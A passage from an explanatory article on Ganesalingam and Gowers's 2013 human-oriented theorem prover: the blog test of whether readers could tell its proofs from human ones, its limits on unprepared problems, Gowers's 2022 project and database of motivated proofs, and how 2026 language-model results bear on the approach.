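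Still, many voters were wrong, including many who felt sure. Across the five polls, 394 of the 1,064 "definitely" votes (37%) went to a proof by one of the two humans. Ganesalingam and Gowers were surprised that so many people got it wrong, since they had not designed the program to fool anyone.

Partway through the voting, a link on the front page of Hacker News, a popular technology forum, brought many new voters. Gowers had noted the numbers shortly before. According to Ganesalingam and Gowers, the proportions did not change very much and the undergraduate always came second. Neither claim quite fits Problem 3. Before the new voters arrived, 55 people had voted for the undergraduate's proof and 49 for the program's, and the program's share of all votes on that problem then rose from 32% to 43%. The earlier voters, who were probably closer to the blog's usual mathematical readership, did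 hardly better than chance on it.

### How far to trust the votes

Some features of the second test made the program easier to spot. For each problem, exactly one of the three write-ups ended with "we are done", and many commenters noticed. Anyone who looked at several problems could use this clue without reading the mathematics. The volunteers also tended to use open balls, which may have been another clue because it made the program's write-ups stand out. A program with more varied endings and a different library might have fooled more people.

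The choice of problems favoured the program, because Ganesalingam and Gowers had run it on all five and seen its proofs before they asked anyone to judge them. A fairer test would have used problems that somebody else picked, with no chance to adjust the program first. Also, only two people wrote the human proofs. If the undergraduate had written more like a textbook, fewer readers might have mistaken those proofs for the program's.

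The voters chose to take part, and nobody knows how much mathematics they knew. Some may never have read a proof about metric spaces. Ganesalingam and Gowers acknowledge that experienced mathematicians may have found the program easy to recognize while less experienced readers gave the wrong answers. The same people could vote on all five problems, and some discussed the polls while voting was open, so neither the 2,803 votes nor the five results are independent.

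Ganesalingam and Gowers concluded only that the output is "not *obviously* written by a computer program", which was their goal. Both tests support that conclusion for these five problems. Their paper opens with a stronger claim, that the program's solutions are hard to distinguish from those a human might write. The votes support this claim less well, since about half of the voters did distinguish them, though the repeated ending helped them do so.

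Neither test can show whether the program reasons like a person, because readers saw only the finished text. Another program could find the same proof by trying millions of combinations, print the same sentences and get the same votes. Ganesalingam and Gowers recognized this, so they required faithfulness. But readers cannot tell from a text whether it is faithful. They would have to compare it with the program's code or its record of each step, and even a perfect match would confirm only what the program did, without showing that mathematicians work the same way.

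## What it could not prove, and what became of the approach

The program solves the eight test problems that come with its code, but Ganesalingam and Gowers had fitted the library to those problems. A referee for the *Journal of Automated Reasoning* tried a problem that they had not prepared, and the program failed to prove that f⁻¹(U) is closed if f is continuous and U is closed.

### The referee's problem

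A set is closed if it contains the limit of every convergent sequence of its points. The numbers from 0 to 10, including both ends, form a closed set. If 10 is left out, the set is not closed, because the sequence 9, 9.9, 9.99, … converges to 10. To prove that f⁻¹(U) is closed, one takes a sequence of points aₙ in f⁻¹(U) that converges to a point a, and shows that a is also in f⁻¹(U).

The default library had a rule for replacing "x is in f⁻¹(U)" with "f(x) is in U" when x was a single point, but no corresponding rule for sequences. A mathematician would hardly count the sequence version as a separate fact.

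After Ganesalingam and Gowers added the rule for sequences, the program found a proof. It deduced that the points f(aₙ) are in U. Since U is closed, it then only had to show that f(aₙ) converges to f(a), which it did from the definitions. For any ε > 0, continuity gives a δ > 0 such that f(aₙ) is within ε of f(a) whenever aₙ is within δ of a, and aₙ is within δ of a from some term onwards.

This proof is correct, but a mathematician would quote the result that continuous functions preserve limits. The researchers added that result as well, and the proof shrank from eight sentences to five.

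The program therefore depends heavily on its library. In the shorter proof, it unpacked the target and combined facts that fitted together exactly, but the user had to know which facts to supply and how advanced they should be. Supplying every known fact would not help, because the program might then prove that the sine function is continuous by arguing that it is differentiable and that differentiable functions are continuous, which uses an advanced fact to prove a simpler one. Mathematicians also rely on background knowledge, but nobody selects it for them to suit each problem.

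In April 2013 the researchers told a reader of Gowers's blog that the program usually failed on new problems, for small technical reasons that were easy to identify. In 2016 they wrote that they had not needed to change the order of the tactics when they tried further problems. Both statements can be true, since the referee's problem required additions to the library but no change to the order. But the order then leads to a proof only after somebody has fixed everything else. Gowers recorded in *Minutes* (2022), the notes of a later project, that in October 2022 he and his colleagues wanted a different approach because a waterfall of this kind fails on other quite simple problems.

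### Problems beyond its reach

One of the program's showcase proofs concerns a function f that always sends different points to different values. It shows that any value in both f(A) and f(B), the sets of values that f takes on A and on B, is also in f(A ∩ B). In July 2022, Gowers and his colleagues listed proving that f(A ∩ B) and f(A) ∩ f(B) are equal for such a function as a problem just beyond the program. The equality adds only the converse, that every value in f(A ∩ B) is in both f(A) and f(B), which is easier to prove and holds for every function.

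The program could not prove that the limit of a sum is the sum of the limits. It could compare numbers but do little arithmetic with them. Bledsoe's group had proved the corresponding theorem about products by computer in 1972, using a technique designed for limits. Ganesalingam and Gowers had ruled out methods specific to one area of mathematics. They also refused to use a package such as Mathematica for the algebra, because that would not model how people do algebra.

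The program also lacked proof by contradiction. The usual proof that a sequence cannot have two limits works by assuming that it has two and deriving a contradiction. The researchers could easily have added a tactic for this, but they did not know what prompts mathematicians to use it, and a program that tried it everywhere would produce strange proofs.

The program also could not solve problems that require a whole sequence or collection of sets, because it could find only single objects. A set is compact if, whenever a collection of open sets covers it, finitely many of those sets cover it. In metric spaces and many more general spaces, every compact set is closed, and proving this requires building a suitable collection of open sets. In April 2013 the researchers said they essentially knew how to make a program do this. In October 2022, Gowers and his new group were still working out which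 steps the proof needs, and identified three they did not yet have.

Constructions become harder still when there are many possible answers. Suppose the task is to find an infinite set of positive whole numbers in which no two different numbers add up to a third. The odd numbers work, because two odd numbers have an even sum. The powers of 2 also work, for a different reason, and so does 1, 2, 4, 7, 12, 20, …, in which each number from the third onwards is one more than the sum of the two before it. A person might think of any of these, but the program had no way to invent them.

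Because the program did not backtrack or look ahead, it also could not find some short proofs. One example is the proof that if ab = ac in a group, then b = c. The proof multiplies both sides by a⁻¹, which makes them more complicated before the extra terms cancel, so the immediate result gives no reason to take this step. Ganesalingam and Gowers suspected that people find it easy because they remember cancelling in ordinary arithmetic.

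Ganesalingam and Gowers said in 2013 that their program could solve only a small class of routine problems. They could have filled several of the gaps by adding the missing steps, but they would not add a step until they understood when a person would take it.

### The 2022 project

Gowers returned to the subject in April 2022 with a grant from the Astera Institute. In *Announcing an automatic theorem proving project*, he outlined an initial period of about three years, with up to three PhD students and two postdocs. The group said on its website, *Human-Oriented Automatic Theorem Proving*, that it would focus on traditional programming, and that it hoped some of the results would also be useful for machine learning.

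Gowers's *Outline of a proof-finding algorithm* (2022) kept much of the 2013 design. The algorithm has similar tactics, including forwards and backwards reasoning, expansions and metavariables, and it also tidies first and uses metavariables only when it is stuck. His example was the theorem that the union of two closed sets is closed, where the first difficulty is choosing a definition of a closed set. One can define it by sequences, by saying that its complement is open, or by saying that every point outside it has some margin around it containing no points of the set. Each definition leads to a sensible proof, and a fixed ranking of tactics gives no reason to prefer one. Gowers wanted later algorithms to take features of the particular problem into account.

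The group tried this on the theorem that A ∩ B is open, which the 2013 program had proved without difficulty. That program began by expanding "A ∩ B is open" because it had no better step available, and the group no longer accepted this as a reason. They eventually justified the expansion as a subtask of removing the symbol ∩, which is necessary to make progress. A rule removes ∩ from statements of the form "x is in A ∩ B", and expanding the definition of "open" produces such a statement.

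It was harder to explain why a program should choose this subtask over sillier ones. The group concluded that no program was likely to pick the right step every time, and that the aim should instead be "ruthlessly efficient pruning of very small search trees". This was a substantial retreat from the 2013 program, which did no searching, though it was meant only for routine problems.

Michal Buran, a member of the group, raised doubts that also apply to the 2013 program. He worried that some of the group's natural-looking proofs were reconstructed afterwards, and that people find proofs in a messier way. He also warned that the group might fit its methods to a few favourite problems unless it tested them on random problems that the program had not seen. Ganesalingam and Gowers had not run such a test in 2013.

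The new group also disagreed about the library. In 2013 the user had to state the triangle inequality in a form that the program could apply directly. Some members wanted to store more reformulations of this kind. Fabian Glöckle, a visiting researcher, opposed these "cheat" results because they would discourage the group from working out how a program could adapt a textbook statement for itself.

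In January 2023 the group demonstrated a web interface with buttons for applying tactics. The user still had to choose the steps and name any library result to be used, and the library was still very small. In February the group worked intensively with Glöckle for two weeks and got a clearer idea of the first algorithm, but not the detailed outline they had hoped for. As a prover, the interface was less advanced than the 2013 program, which ran by itself. The group's minutes, which run to March 2023, record no problem that its software solved and other provers could not.

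### Collecting motivated proofs

The project also had a theoretical aim. A motivated proof, in Gowers's sense, lets the reader see where each idea comes from. In *What library reasoning is acceptable in a motivated proof?*, Gowers (2022) set out to find a finite set of tactics that generates all such proofs. The tactics must exclude "rabbits out of a hat", such as introducing an object that nothing in the problem has suggested. By this standard, a proof that announces δ = min{η, θ} in its first line is unmotivated, although many readers in the 2013 blog test would have preferred it. The 2013 program's proofs, which show how it arrived at δ, come much closer to being motivated.

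Gowers's group later won funding to build a database of motivated proofs. Gowers reported in *Creating a database of motivated proofs* (September 2025) that the Astera grant had supported several PhD students and a couple of postdocs. In *Towards a database of motivated proofs* (2026), he argued that much mathematical writing is full of definitions and lemmas whose purpose becomes clear only much later, which makes it poor material for students learning to do research and for training AI systems. *Data for Mathematical Copilots* (2024) makes a similar case and credits the idea of a motivated proof to Pólya in 1949.

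By March 2026 the group had a working prototype of a platform where people can enter such proofs, built mainly by group member Anand Tadipatri. Gowers called it very preliminary. The database continues the 2013 program's focus on the order of discovery, but it collects proofs from people rather than finding them. If it helps to produce a stronger prover, that prover will probably be a machine-learning system that learns from examples rather than following a ranking worked out by hand.

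The 2013 hope that later programs in the series would solve problems beyond all other automatic provers has therefore not come true so far. Gowers himself has treated the future of the approach as an open question, in a talk at the Isaac Newton Institute in Cambridge entitled *What role is there, if any, for human-oriented automatic theorem proving today?*

### Understanding search or outgrowing it

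Ganesalingam and Gowers had argued that extensive search leads to a combinatorial explosion, and that a prover can avoid it only if its makers understand how people do. In December 2022, Gowers's group generalized the argument by comparing finding a proof to finding a path through a huge tree, in which every fork is a state of the problem and every branch is a possible step. No efficient method exists for finding a path through an arbitrary tree of this size. Since people do find proofs, the group reasoned that they must recognize progress from something in the statements, but it did not manage to identify what that is.

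The opposing view is that researchers do not need to know. In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that general methods win in the long run because they can use ever more computation. In chess, Go and speech recognition, programs with built-in human knowledge did well at first, then lost to programs that relied on search and learning. On this view, there was no need to spend years ranking the prover's 27 tactics, because a larger system would learn the ranking for itself.

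The results of 2026 strongly favour Sutton's side. Castelvecchi (2026), in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?*, reported that many of the recent advances came from general-purpose language models without special mathematical training, though the models were still mostly reusing techniques from the literature. In August, Gowers, in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, discussed ten major problems that OpenAI had just solved. One concerns networks in which every two points are joined by a line in one of k colours. The number of points needed to guarantee a triangle of a single colour turned out to grow faster than exponentially in k. Gowers had not necessarily expected to see this settled in his lifetime.

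He did see a pattern in what the models were good at. According to The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs*, his post distinguished proving that something always holds from finding one case where it fails, a task that allows repeated guessing. But he added that language models "can find proofs of difficult statements as well".

These systems still have to control their searches. *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) describes how an AI system found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra, and suggests that it combined an intuition acquired in training with extensive search. If so, Ganesalingam and Gowers were right that search needs guidance, but wrong that somebody would first have to understand how people guide it. A human-oriented prover might still need far less computation, but nobody has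 built one strong enough to compare. We might also learn something from such a prover about how people think, which was always part of Gowers's interest in the subject.

### Fluent proofs without human steps

Language models also bear on Ganesalingam and Gowers's 2013 claim that their program could not write as it does without closely mirroring human thinking. In the journal version, they wrote only that turning a proof unlike a human's into prose like the program's would need very complex processing, and that building the prover on human steps looked much easier.

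In *A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro*, Gowers (2026) described a system that writes good mathematical prose although nobody built it on an analysis of human steps. He gave it a problem about sets of k whole numbers and the sums of their pairs. The set {0, 1, 3} gives six different sums (0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6), while {0, 1, 2} gives only five. The mathematician Mel Nathanson had shown that sets of k numbers between 0 and 2ᵏ − 1 are enough to produce every possible number of sums, and asked whether smaller numbers would do. In 17 minutes the model found a construction in which the largest number grows only like k². For k = 20, Nathanson's limit is about a million, while k² is 400.

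The model's first write-up was slightly rambling, so Gowers asked for one in the style of a typical mathematical preprint and received it two and a half minutes later. The model then improved a harder result by Isaac Rajagopal, an MIT student, who called the model's main idea original and clever. Gowers, who contributed no mathematics, judged that the result would make a reasonable chapter of a PhD thesis.

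Human-style prose does not require a prover with tactics modelled on human steps. Assuming that it did was a sensible engineering judgement in 2013, when the researchers had only templates and simple editing rules to work with, but such prose no longer shows that a system reasons as humans do. Language models may have picked up human ways of reasoning, along with the style, from the enormous amount of human mathematics they learn from. The prose alone cannot establish this, since the same model can present the same argument in a rambling style or a polished one.

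The 2013 program's write-ups were faithful, and anyone can see how it found a proof by reading its record of each step. Gowers had no such assurance about the 17-minute proof. Nathanson's construction relies on powers of 2, which the model replaced with a more efficient set that mathematicians already knew about. Gowers thought this replacement becomes obvious once Nathanson's argument is described differently, but he concluded that it was "very hard to say" whether the model had found it that way.
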